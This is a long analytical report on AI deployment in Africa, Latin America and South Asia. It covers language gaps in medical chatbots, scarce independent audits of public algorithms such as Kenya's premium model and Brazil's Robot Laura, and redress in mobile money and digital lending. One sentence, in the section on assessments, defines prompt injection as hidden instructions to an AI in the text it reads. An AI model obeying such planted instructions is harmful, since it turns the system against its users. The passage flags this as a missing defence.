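The UN panel says that gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing", and cites three works. Judging by their titles, two are surveys of social bias in AI and the third is a list of research questions, so they are unlikely to contain evidence of a trend in accuracy. Direct measurements show a gap that varies greatly with the model, the language and the task.

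*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of health questions, which ran 56 models on 9,670 questions in 12 languages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 77 percent across the languages. Nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. Some of that gap may come from the test itself, because AI translated the questions and medical experts checked only samples. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

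Part of the gap looks easy to close with extra training. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on additional medical questions in the 12 languages, its average accuracy rose from 44 to 62 percent. Across the models they trained this way, the largest improvement in a low-resource language was more than threefold.

Results on general tasks are just as uneven. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers 14 African languages, and every model it tested scored higher in English than it did on average in the African languages. Gemini 2.0, now an old model, came close to its English score in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic at sorting texts by topic, a much easier task than giving medical advice. Results on harder tasks are much worse. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), which has 7,500 question-and-answer pairs in 15 African languages, models with downloadable weights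 scored near zero on open-ended questions about images when the question came in the local language or as speech. Failures with speech particularly affect people who cannot read.

The most encouraging health result is for the frontier model in the Hausa study, but it rests on only eight answers because many of the model's calls failed. The model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, with no harmful answers, and Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the language itself is not the obstacle. The other 120 of the study's 128 responses came from five small models answering 12 questions in two languages. The averages for malaria and sickle cell disease are what 20 answers from the small models alone would give, so all eight frontier answers seem to have been about tuberculosis, four in each language. Four good answers show that a model can give sound advice in Hausa, but not that it does so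 reliably. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, no harmful answers in four is consistent with a true rate of harmful answers as high as 53 percent.

Evidence on health questions in South Asian languages is even scarcer. Yang and colleagues' dataset includes Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but they did not train or test models in those languages. Safeguards can also be weaker in low-resource languages. Gabriel and colleagues cite IndicSafe, a test in 12 South Asian languages, which showed that safeguards do not transfer reliably between languages.

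The gap on health questions was therefore still present in 2025 models, and it is very wide in the small models that run offline. It may now be small for frontier models in widely spoken African languages, but four answers about tuberculosis are not enough evidence to justify deploying a dosing chatbot.

### What better models would fix

Failures in language may largely disappear as models improve. Better models and targeted training both raise scores, and small models may eventually match today's best ones. Languages with very little text will probably be the last to improve, and someone will still have to test models in each language to know when they are good enough.

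Greater capability helps less when a population is missing from the data. A strong model could apply local malaria rates correctly if a clinic supplied them, and it might already have learned them from published research. It cannot reliably provide a rate that nobody has measured. Health ministries and researchers would need to collect that data even if the model's reasoning were perfect.

Better models help least with problems caused by poor infrastructure. A better small model would help a clinic that is often offline, and AI support has already improved care in some Kenyan clinics. But no model can treat the eye disease it finds or bring a doctor closer. At most, it can account for the shortage by checking how far away the clinic is before recommending a visit.

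Fewer errors help users who cannot check answers, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Suppose an early model gets 10 percent of answers wrong and users notice half of the errors because many are gibberish. Its successor gets 1 percent wrong, but the errors are fluent and users notice one in 20. Unnoticed errors fall from 5 percent of answers to 0.95 percent, but total harm would still rise if people asked the successor more than about five times as many questions.

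Nigatu and colleagues tried to fix Google's translations from English into Amharic and Tigrinya without changing its software. They either had a language model rephrase the English first or translated it into Arabic and then into the target language. Both methods produced more sentences without errors. But "antibiotics" still became "insecticide" in Tigrinya, and the researchers warn that a clearer sentence can give a patient an unambiguous instruction to take insecticide.

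## Independent audits of systems already in use

Tests before release can miss faults that complaints may not reveal afterwards. Since October 2024, Kenya has used software to set health-insurance premiums for people without payslips. The software uses 43 variables, such as a household's roofing material and whether it owns a radio, to estimate the household's consumption, and the premium is 2.75 percent of that estimate. A household that pays too much may complain, but a rich one that pays too little has no reason to, so an agency that waited for complaints would miss the undercharging.

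An audit can find errors that nobody has complained about, because the auditor checks cases whether or not anyone is unhappy. For Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), reporters rebuilt the model and compared its estimates with what households in a government survey actually consumed. The model overestimated the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households. An audit can also estimate how many people an error affects and trace it to a cause. Lighthouse Reports attributes the errors in Kenya to linear regression, which pulls estimates towards the middle, making the poor look richer and the rich look poorer.

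An audit is *second-party* if someone with a stake in the system commissions it, and *third-party* if the auditor is wholly independent.

### Fewer than twenty in ten years

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments from the past decade of AI systems deployed in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or ten to fifteen by its strictest definition. In a 2024 paper for the Harvard Kennedy School, Sebastian Smart analysed 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The United Kingdom has 524 firms that supply AI assurance, by its government's count.

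The few cases range from academic tests to court-ordered examinations. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta from its published methodology and found that the training data were contaminated. In a lawsuit over Buenos Aires's facial recognition system, court-ordered examinations showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted the system to people on that list. A judge declared the system unconstitutional. In India, three academic audits tested commercial face and speech recognition. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

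Galdon Clavell and Magaard's count needs checking because Eticas sells audits, its nonprofit arm published their paper, and they urge funders to pay for more audits. Much of the paper's evidence is also Eticas's own work. They disclose all this.

The count is probably too low. Chile's GobLab, a university team, has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments, and Eticas has done thirteen. Together these would exceed twenty, so the count is right only if each group's assessments were counted as one or left out. The count also omits the Kenyan investigation because the paper excludes journalism, although the reporters used much the same method as the Salta researchers, whose study the paper includes.

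The paper's larger omission is medical research. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial AI products on X-rays from South Africa. *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* covers another product. Studies like these arguably meet the paper's own definition of an audit. But even if there were three times as many audits as the paper counts, most of Latin America's 234 known algorithms would not have one.

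### The model that scored 3.9 million children

The paper's most detailed evidence comes from Eticas's 2019–2020 audit of a model that a Latin American government uses to find children who need protection. The model combines 280 variables from seven administrative sources, in a dataset of 3.9 million children, and produces monthly priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name neither the country nor the institutions because of a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't check their account.

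Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicts whether the child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. This stand-in, or *proxy*, was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, sometimes because the agency never hears of them. If the model gives one of these children a low score, its developers' statistics count that as a success.

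The model's headline figure was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.94. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who entered the programme than to one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC summarises performance across every possible alert threshold, but the childhood offices use only one, at which the model detected 73 percent of the children who entered the programme.

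About 3 children in 1,000 do so. If alerts go to the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, the results for 100,000 children would be:

| | Entered the programme | Did not enter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the flags are correct, and the model misses 81 of the 300 cases. It is still much better than chance, since 5,000 children picked at random would include only about 15 cases. Whether that is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. Offering help to 23 families to reach one such child could be worthwhile, but investigating them all for neglect would be much harder to justify.

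The AUC doesn't depend on how common these cases are, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right that their rarity inflates it. Rarity does lower the share of flags that are correct. If 3 children in 100 entered the programme, and the model kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 32 percent of flags would be correct and the AUC would still be 0.94. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard are right that a caseworker who hears "94 percent accurate" will put too much trust in a low score.

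Even the 73 percent doesn't cover 16- and 17-year-olds or children without information about their parents, because the developers left both groups out of training and testing. The model still scores these children every month, and nobody has measured how often it is wrong about them.

Eticas also found that indigenous children received higher risk scores than others, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be rated high-risk. The real risks may also differ between these groups, so the gaps don't prove that the model is biased. Eticas recommended measuring the model's effectiveness separately for each group, which would help to determine whether it is.

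Complaints would have revealed very little of this. A family might object to an unwanted visit, but a child the model overlooked has no decision to appeal.

### Robot Laura

Eticas has also audited Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 Laura had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full, and Laura's makers took part voluntarily. The report, *Robô Laura*, analyses 2,874 records from one hospital in southern Brazil.

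Laura's developers trained it to predict death in hospital, and it raises far more alarms than there are deaths. It flagged 31 percent of the men, of whom 17 percent died, and 26 percent of the women, of whom 12 percent died. In return, it missed only 5 to 6 percent of deaths. The results by age and sex were:

| Patients | Deaths missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
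| Women 18–39 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 17 of 28 (61%) |
| Men 40–59 | 2 of 60 (3%) | 44 of 102 (43%) |
| Women 40–59 | 4 of 52 (8%) | 66 of 114 (58%) |
| Men 60 and over | 9 of 155 (6%) | 144 of 290 (50%) |
| Women 60 and over | 6 of 122 (5%) | 140 of 256 (55%) |

The auditors concluded that Laura underestimates the risk to women aged 18 to 39 and advised warning hospital staff. But the miss rate for that group is based on a single death. Among patients under 60, Laura missed 5 of 64 deaths in women and 3 of 80 in men. If Laura detected deaths equally well in both sexes, chance would still produce a difference at least this unfavourable to women about one time in four.

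The low share of correct alarms for young women suggests that Laura overestimates their risk, since a false alarm means that it rated a patient's risk too high. The auditors instead treat the low share as a sign that Laura underestimates their risk. Across all ages, 56 percent of alarms for women and 47 percent of alarms for men were false. Some of that gap is expected because fewer of the women died. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been for patients who survived because the alarm brought a nurse in time.

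So the audit's main warning is weaker than it sounds. Readers can work this out because the bank published the counts behind it, but they can't check the child-welfare audit in the same way. The report also has useful findings that don't depend on small numbers. For example, hospitals were not telling all their staff how Laura's accuracy varied between groups of patients.

### Thirteen lighter assessments

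Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen AI projects in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific with FAIR Forward, an initiative of the German development agency GIZ. The assessments were less extensive than audits, and most took place early in a project, when changes are easier to make. Development teams shared their documents, code and data.

For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields from photographs, auditors recommended balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before releasing any. For a landslide warning system in Rwanda, they recommended adding data on population and construction so that the maps would show where people live now. A platform that advises farmers in Kenya and India had careful checks on its answers but no structured defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in the text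 it reads. It also had no plan for responding to AI incidents.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say they found significant risks in every system. They also note that a team that fixes every problem gets no certificate, contract or extra funding for it. These assessments show that outsiders can examine AI projects where money and infrastructure are limited, as long as the developers cooperate. These developers had a reason to cooperate because FAIR Forward was supporting all of their projects.

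### Amnesty's failed audit in Telangana

In the Indian state of Telangana, a system called Samagra Vedika helps decide who receives welfare. According to the Pulitzer Center, officials have had to consult it since 2016 and must give reasons and evidence to overrule it.

Samagra Vedika uses *entity resolution* to work out which records in different databases belong to the same person. Names and addresses vary in spelling, so the software scores how similar two records are and treats them as a match if the score is above some threshold. If the threshold is too loose, a poor widow may be recorded as owning a stranger's car and lose her benefits, while a threshold that is too strict may lead the state to pay the same person twice. In January 2024, Al Jazeera reported that people had lost benefits because of errors such as wrongly attributed car ownership.

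Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika. Public agencies had refused to disclose details, saying the software belonged to a private company, Posidex. Indian law allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but the authority didn't consider whether it was. Amnesty then planned to test EntityMatch, the commercial product Samagra Vedika is based on, by feeding it invented records and seeing which ones it matched. The software cost too much, and Amnesty never finished the audit. Posidex did not reply to Amnesty's letter about its findings before Amnesty published them.

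Even a successful test would have left gaps, because EntityMatch isn't identical to the state's customised version and invented records can't show how many real families lost benefits. Amnesty would have needed the state's own data to find that number. A legal right to information doesn't always secure it. The Pulitzer Center also published an account by a reporter investigating Indian welfare algorithms who won an appeal for government files but never received them.

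Kenya's Social Health Authority ignored the reporters' request until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond. It then disclosed the model's formula and variables but not the weight of each variable. The reporters estimated the weights from the household survey that the authority had used, which they could do because the model is simple and the data was available. They warn that their version may differ from the real one.

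### Is the obstacle money or skill?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody with power over these systems has to commission them. They accept that auditing skills are scarce everywhere, but believe that people will develop them once someone pays for the work. As precedents, they cite the financial auditors who multiplied after the US securities laws of the 1930s and the environmental assessors who emerged after the World Bank introduced its lending rules.

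In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended using AI to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, with targets of 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, according to *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*. The targets gave manufacturers and health ministries a standard to test against, and evaluations have continued to appear. *Bridging the analog divide* evaluates a product that the organization recently endorsed, and its data is public. Five of the seven institutions behind the study by Qin and colleagues are in South Africa.

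But these researchers already knew how to run tuberculosis studies. A welfare ministry that wants to audit an eligibility algorithm may have no such specialists. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey in which only 37 percent of people who call themselves algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit. They say their own audits are cheap because Eticas has done several hundred audits and assessments, which suggests that experience is valuable and slow to acquire.

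Being able to audit a system is also different from being able to act on the result. The digital rights group EFF (2024) writes that Latin American states have deployed these systems with too little institutional capacity, though it doesn't measure the shortfall. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint" in one section of their paper, giving the example of a landslide warning that is worthless if nobody can carry it to the village. That section is hard to reconcile with their main claim that the gap "is not, at root, a capacity problem".

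The claim is most convincing for the cost of a first audit. A small experienced team can already examine an important system if someone pays for it and provides access. Regular audits of hundreds of systems would require many more teams. If each of Latin America's 234 algorithms needed an audit every three years, and a team could complete four a year, the region would need about 20 teams. Training them would take years, even with plenty of money. Paying for audits also would not by itself give a ministry the staff to act on them.

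### Making audits a condition of funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to use their leverage to require independent evaluation. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, and that about a dozen institutions provide most of it. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition, and they raise the same concern about the $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation.

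Their proposal would put five commitments into grants and loans:

- Require independent evaluation from design through deployment, in proportion to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the deployment budget.
- Measure what happens to the people affected, with help from local communities and experts, instead of only testing the model.
- Build AI risks into the funder's existing checks on applicants and its evaluations of programmes.
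- Secure publication by contract before there are any findings to suppress.
- Pay for tests and data that anyone can use with any company's model.

They add that the auditors should come from the regions where the systems run. A government could also put the same terms in its procurement contracts.

The fourth commitment matters most, because the institution that commissions an audit often has a reason to keep the findings secret. The child-welfare audit took place because a funder asked for it, yet it remained secret. A bad result embarrasses the funder as well as the ministry. If both have already agreed to publish, they would have to break a contract to suppress the findings.

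Publishing an audit also lets people beyond the institutions that bought or built the system act on it, such as a judge, a journalist or another ministry considering the same product. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* supports this by comparing two of Eticas's own audits. The published one informed Laura's makers and a regional policy programme, while the confidential child-welfare report "informed no one". The comparison is weak because Laura's makers had volunteered and so were probably more willing to listen. Eticas also admits that it doesn't know whether the ministry adopted any of its recommendations.

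The paper's better evidence comes from medicine, where journals began in 2005 to require advance registration of clinical trials as a condition of publication. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57 percent before the requirement to 8 percent after it. Other things may have changed in those years, but a drop that large suggests researchers had been reporting their results selectively. A publication clause could limit the same kind of selection in audits. An EU-funded research project has already published *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency. Eticas's audit of a national job-matching algorithm in Latin America is still unpublished.

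Audit requirements can also fail. New York City requires employers that use hiring algorithms to publish an annual bias audit, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered did so. All of those that published reported acceptable results, but the test they used can miss discrimination against particular groups. A funder that requires audits would therefore have to choose carefully what they measure and withhold money from projects that don't comply. Its requirements also wouldn't cover systems that a company or government pays for itself.

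Publication does not guarantee a correction either. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) revealed that days before Kenya launched its premium system, the consultancy IDinsight told the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households", but the government went ahead. After the reporters published their findings in May 2026, the Social Health Authority insisted that its model was fair and protected low-income households, according to Nyambura's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (2026).

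One of the system's early developers told Africa Uncensored that the government had knowingly chosen to overcharge some poor households instead of undercharging rich ones, reasoning that poor people could appeal. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, appealed through the automated line and was rejected without a reason.

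## Complaints and redress: the record of mobile money and digital credit

Florence Atieno's appeal is a single case, and there is little data on how often complaints about AI decisions succeed. Mobile money has a longer record. It spread through Africa while it was still lightly regulated, and researchers have since asked thousands of customers what went wrong, whether they complained and whether they got their money back.

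### How M-Pesa began without a payments law

M-Pesa lets people hold money in an account tied to their phone number and send it by text message. They deposit and withdraw cash through agents, often small shopkeepers. Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile operator, launched the service in March 2007, when about a fifth of Kenyans had a bank account.

The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study written with Kenya's central bank, describes how Safaricom got permission to offer M-Pesa. The central bank's lawyers decided that M-Pesa was not banking. Customers' money would sit in a trust account at a commercial bank, where Safaricom could not lend it or use it to fund its business. The central bank had no clear authority over transfers by companies that weren't banks, so it chose not to interfere.

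Safaricom wanted more certainty than that. In February 2007, the acting governor issued a short letter of no objection, which let the service start on four conditions. Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud and loss of money or privacy, guard against money laundering, keep records that regulators could inspect, and obey existing laws in its dealings with agents and customers.

M-Pesa had four million customers by September 2008. Banks complained that it escaped the rules they had to follow, and in December the finance minister asked for an audit. The central bank already had a technical review by the consultancy Consult Hyperion, but that was weak reassurance because the firm had developed M-Pesa's software. The central bank had also commissioned a survey of more than 3,000 customers, which found that more than 80 percent were happy with the service. Customers often complained that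 agents ran out of cash, and a few reported attempted fraud.

Kenya passed a payments act in 2011 but did not issue detailed regulations until August 2014. Until then, the central bank set its requirements for providers in letters like the one it sent Safaricom. By the time the regulations came out, 59 percent of adults were actively using mobile money, according to the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body.

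The benefits in those years were probably large. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all Kenyan households, out of poverty. Families saved more and coped better with bad times, and some women moved from farming into business. The national total is extrapolated from the households in the study, according to MIT News. But even if the effect was much smaller, Kenyans would have lost a great deal by waiting until 2014.

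### Loans by phone

Mobile money also made it easy to lend by phone. The first *digital credit* product was launched in Kenya in 2012. Digital credit is a small loan that a customer requests on a phone and software approves, usually within minutes. The software scores applicants on data such as their past mobile-money payments.

For years, nobody had the data to tell how borrowers were faring, according to *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa* by CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion. About five years after the first loans, CGAP, the central bank, the national statistics bureau and the research trust FSD Kenya helped to fill the gap with a phone survey of more than 3,000 Kenyans. CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution* reports that more than a third of those with a mobile phone had used digital credit. CGAP found that 47 percent of digital borrowers had repaid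 a loan late and 12 percent had defaulted.

A complaints line would probably have missed this. Someone who repays late has no obvious complaint, since the lender has kept to its terms, and is likely to blame a bad month of business. Only a survey of many borrowers shows that nearly half of them have had the same trouble. A rate that high suggests that lenders were approving many loans that people struggled to afford. It does not prove that the loans did harm, because a borrower who pays a week late may still be better off. CGAP also examined more than 20 million Tanzanian loans, most of them tiny, and recommended slowing the market down.

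Late payers could also be blacklisted. By 2017, lenders had reported 2.7 million Kenyans to credit bureaus for late payment or default, according to a study on the Microfinance Gateway (2017). The study covered listings for every kind of loan and called for more research on the role of digital ones, as a passage quoted by Business Today shows. News reports nonetheless often blame digital lenders for all 2.7 million. The consequences could be out of proportion to a small loan. A bureau kept the record for five years after the borrower repaid, and banks could use it to refuse credit. Candidates for public office also needed a certificate showing they were not listed as defaulters, according to Nation's *Know the heavy cost of late repayment before taking digital credit*.

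### Ten years to a licence

Most of the new lenders took no deposits, so banking law did not cover them. Parliament gave the central bank power over them in 2021, and rules followed in March 2022, ten years after the first digital loans. The central bank says public concern about high prices, unethical debt collection and misuse of personal data led to the rules. Kim and Duvendack (2025) review research reporting that some lenders had used illegal methods to collect debts, but add that academics have barely studied the problem.

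Central Banking's *Central Bank of Kenya orders digital credit firms to ‘cease and desist’* reported that 288 lenders applied in the first round and 10 received licences. The other 278 applications stayed pending while the central bank waited for paperwork. The cease-and-desist order applied to lenders that had not applied for a licence. By October 2026 Kenya had 281 licensed lenders, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). That is about a third of the more than 800 applications since 2022.

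Digital lending has kept growing while licensing is unfinished. Outstanding digital loans doubled in the year to June 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026), though some of the growth may only reflect more lenders entering the official count.

It is harder to judge how strictly the central bank enforces the rules. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) gives the number of licences and loans, but not of penalties or resolved complaints. It offers the public an email address for reporting unregulated lenders. The bank's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026) concedes that "many challenges" still weaken the system and proposes new rules with an enforceable code of conduct, pricing parameters and a complaints mechanism. However, its cost-benefit analysis says the rules will affect only banks that break the law, and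 not the public. The lenders covered by the rules are not banks, so the passage probably comes from another document.

Many borrowers were still in difficulty three years after the rules were introduced. For *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*, Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,000 users of digital financial services at markets in two cities and two rural counties. Among those with mobile loans, 55 percent had failed to repay on time in the past year. A third of people who had used mobile loans or other consumer credit reported harassment by debt collectors. These figures can't show whether the rules helped, because the 2017 survey sampled people differently and asked whether they had *ever* paid late. They do show that the abuses that led to licensing continue, even though hundreds of lenders are now licensed.

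### What customers do when they lose money

The same researchers asked customers in Kenya and Uganda about complaints. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) report the Ugandan results in *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025*. Neither sample is nationally representative, since half of those interviewed lived in big cities.

| | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past year | 14% | 9% |
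| Sought redress, among those who lost money to fraud, unclear fees or poor service | 43% | 27% |
| Recovered some or all of the money, among those who sought redress for a loss | 41% | 20% |
| Satisfied with the outcome, among all who sought redress | 68% | 61% |

About 18 percent of losses in Kenya and 5 percent in Uganda lead to any repayment, estimated by multiplying the second and third rows. The estimate is rough because the two rows cover slightly different kinds of loss. Mobile money is also a favourable case, since customers usually know that they have lost money and roughly how much.

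Rates of seeking redress elsewhere are in the same range. The rate in Tanzania was 35 percent, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Tanzania 2025* (2025). The organization also reported in a newsletter that about half of those in Nigeria who had faced hidden fees or fraud sought redress.

Fraud victims who don't complain may be making a sensible choice. In Uganda, the median victim lost $22 in the latest fraud, so with a 20 percent chance of recovery, a complaint would be worth at most about $4.40 on average. Nearly a fifth of Ugandans who complained had to spend money to do so, $4.32 on average, and they could expect to gain almost nothing even before counting their time. In Kenya, the median loss was $19 and a complaint was worth up to about $7.80, while those who spent money on one spent $3.09 on average. More Kenyans complained, as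 one would expect if people weigh the cost against the chance of success.

Kenyans usually complained by phone, and most often about money they had sent to the wrong number. They approached providers, network operators, agents, and government agencies including the police. A quarter of those interviewed had struggled to reach customer care in the past year. Many customers may never learn where to complain. In a 2017 review of providers' contracts, the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, found that only 39 percent of them described an in-house way of resolving disputes.

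The satisfaction figures are a poor guide to whether people got redress. About half of the cases did not involve lost money, and a customer may be pleased with a polite answer about a network fault. A provider that published only its satisfaction rate would look much more successful than one that published its recovery rate.

### Annan's experiment in Ghana

Customers can also lose money to agents. Providers set the official charges for deposits and withdrawals, but an agent can ask for more and keep the difference. In *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, Annan (2023) tested in 130 local markets in eastern Ghana whether giving customers information could stop this.

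Annan measured overcharging without relying on complaints. He trained local residents to pose as customers and gave them cash and a script to make real transactions. Agents charged more than the official price on 22 percent of the 663 transactions. Customers had little chance of noticing. When researchers asked them the official charge for two transactions, the median customer was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for agents. Paying agents for correct answers raised their accuracy to 95 percent, so most overcharging was probably deliberate.

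Before the experiment, 59 percent of customers believed that agents had overcharged them. Annan concludes that customers overestimated misconduct, but this compares a share of customers with a share of transactions. If each transaction carries an independent 22 percent chance of an overcharge, 63 percent of customers will have overpaid at least once after four transactions. Customers' suspicions may have been about right, even if they couldn't tell which charges were wrong.

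Annan randomly assigned the markets to four groups. In 31 of them, customers near one agent learned the official prices of common transactions. In 32, they received a free phone number for reporting abuse to the provider or the authorities. Another 35 markets received both, and 32 received neither. Field staff visited three times over two months in late 2019 and told the agents what customers had learned. The mystery shoppers returned about eight months later.

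| | Change in share of transactions overcharged, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official prices | −18 | −37 to 0 |
| Number for reporting abuse | −22 | −40 to −3 |
| Both | −21 | −39 to −3 |
| Any of the three | −21 | −38 to −4 |

In the markets that received no information, agents overcharged on 29 percent of transactions. The programme cut this by nearly three-quarters, to about 8 percent, although the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be much smaller. Other agents in the same localities, whose customers had received no information, improved by a similar amount. Customers also used mobile money more, and agents' mobile-money sales rose by about 55 percent. The programme cost about $4 per person.

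Either kind of information worked about as well alone as both did together. That is surprising if detection requires both, because a customer who knows the price may have nowhere to report an overcharge, and one with a phone number may not recognise an overcharge. One explanation is that agents changed their behaviour before anyone had to complain. A customer who knows the price can refuse to pay more or go to another shop, and an agent who fears a report can't be sure which customers know the price. The threat of detection can therefore deter overcharging even when customers lack some of what they need to report it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the combination, which did increase saving more.

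Cheap information like this could only partly replace a regulator. It let customers check charges themselves, which is some of what inspectors do, but it depended on somebody else having already set an official price and on providers or authorities who could warn an agent or take away a licence. The version with prices alone relied least on those punishments and had the least certain effect.

The provider did not run such a programme either, although higher sales would have increased its revenue. When Annan asked 29 of its managers to predict the results, most expected no effect. A regulator or charity may therefore have to start a programme that would benefit the company.

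Competition may also help. In a later experiment in rural Ghana, adding new agents halved misconduct, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*. Displaying prices might help too, but agents who profit from customers' ignorance have little reason to do so. In Uganda, 27 percent of agents had no visible price list and 8 percent of customers had paid an extra fee in their latest transaction. In Kenya, 11 percent of agents had no list and almost nobody had paid extra. A comparison of two countries can't establish the cause. In *Competition for Transparency*, Annan, Gupta and Pizatella-Haswell (2025) registered a trial in 175 Ghanaian communities to find out what persuades agents to put up a price poster.

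### AI in lending and fraud

By May 2026, Kenya's licensed digital lenders had granted 8.37 million loans. In the allAfrica opinion article *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), Kevin Mutiso writes that models, not credit officers, assessed the applications. He is probably right about most of them, because a lender that approves small loans within minutes can hardly have a person read each application. The total alone does not prove this, since it averages about 33,000 loans per lender, which a modest staff could have reviewed over several years.

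Borrowers have less evidence of a mistake than the customers in Annan's study did. An official price is the same for everyone, so customers can detect an overcharge by checking a poster. If software sets the cost of each loan according to the borrower's score, two neighbours may pay different rates for good reasons or bad ones, and neither can tell which. A lender could publish its maximum rate, but that would not reveal an error in someone's score. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejects have even less evidence because they have not lost any money, which is also why the redress rates in the Kenyan and Ugandan surveys exclude them.

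Fraudsters also use AI. INTERPOL's 2026 report on Africa links AI to 55 percent of reported cybercrime and puts losses at $484 million, according to the OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage. That link could cover both a faked video call from a relative and an ordinary scam message whose grammar a chatbot had corrected.

The losses that reach the police may also be a small part of the total. Blackmon and colleagues found an average annual fraud loss of $9.08 per person in their Kenyan sample, including people who lost nothing. Across Kenya's 30.8 million users of digital finance, that would be about $280 million, more than half of INTERPOL's figure for all of Africa. The Kenyan estimate is probably too high, because the sample has too many city dwellers, who are more often victims, and INTERPOL may be counting different crimes. But even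 half the Kenyan estimate would be more than a quarter of INTERPOL's figure.

AI has not clearly made fraud attempts more common. In Kenya, 69 percent of users surveyed in 2021, before chatbots were widely available, said they had faced an attempt in the previous year, and 70 percent said so in 2025. The first survey was by phone and the second in person, so the comparison could miss a modest change. AI may also have made attempts more convincing without reaching more people.

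A victim of AI-assisted fraud can ask for the money back without knowing that AI was involved. But a developer that wants to stop criminals from using its model needs that information, and victims' reports will rarely include it.

### What carries over to AI advice

When a mobile payment is lost, the customer has a text message showing the amount, time and recipient. Even with such records, a third of Kenyans who paid an unclear fee never learned why they were charged. A mother who misunderstands a chatbot's dosing advice may still have the message, but it doesn't record a loss and it looks correct to her. If only 18 percent of known losses in Kenya lead to any repayment, the share repaid for losses from bad advice is likely to be much lower.

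A possible counterpart to Annan's price information is a card from a clinic showing the right dose of common medicines by a child's weight, with a picture of the spoon. Parents could check the chatbot's answers against it. This would work only for questions with a short, settled answer. The price information probably succeeded because agents knew the official charge and feared exposure, but a card won't stop a chatbot from misinterpreting a word for "spoon". The card could prevent individual overdoses, though fixing the fault would require someone to report the discrepancy to the charity or developer. Deterrence would work better on a lender that deliberately overcharges through its software.

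Mystery shopping transfers more easily to chatbots. Testers who speak the language could put the same dosing questions to a chatbot every month and compare its answers with national guidelines. They would need no cash or travel, and a fault they found would affect every user, whereas each of Annan's shoppers learned about only one agent. The hard part is choosing questions in the words parents use.

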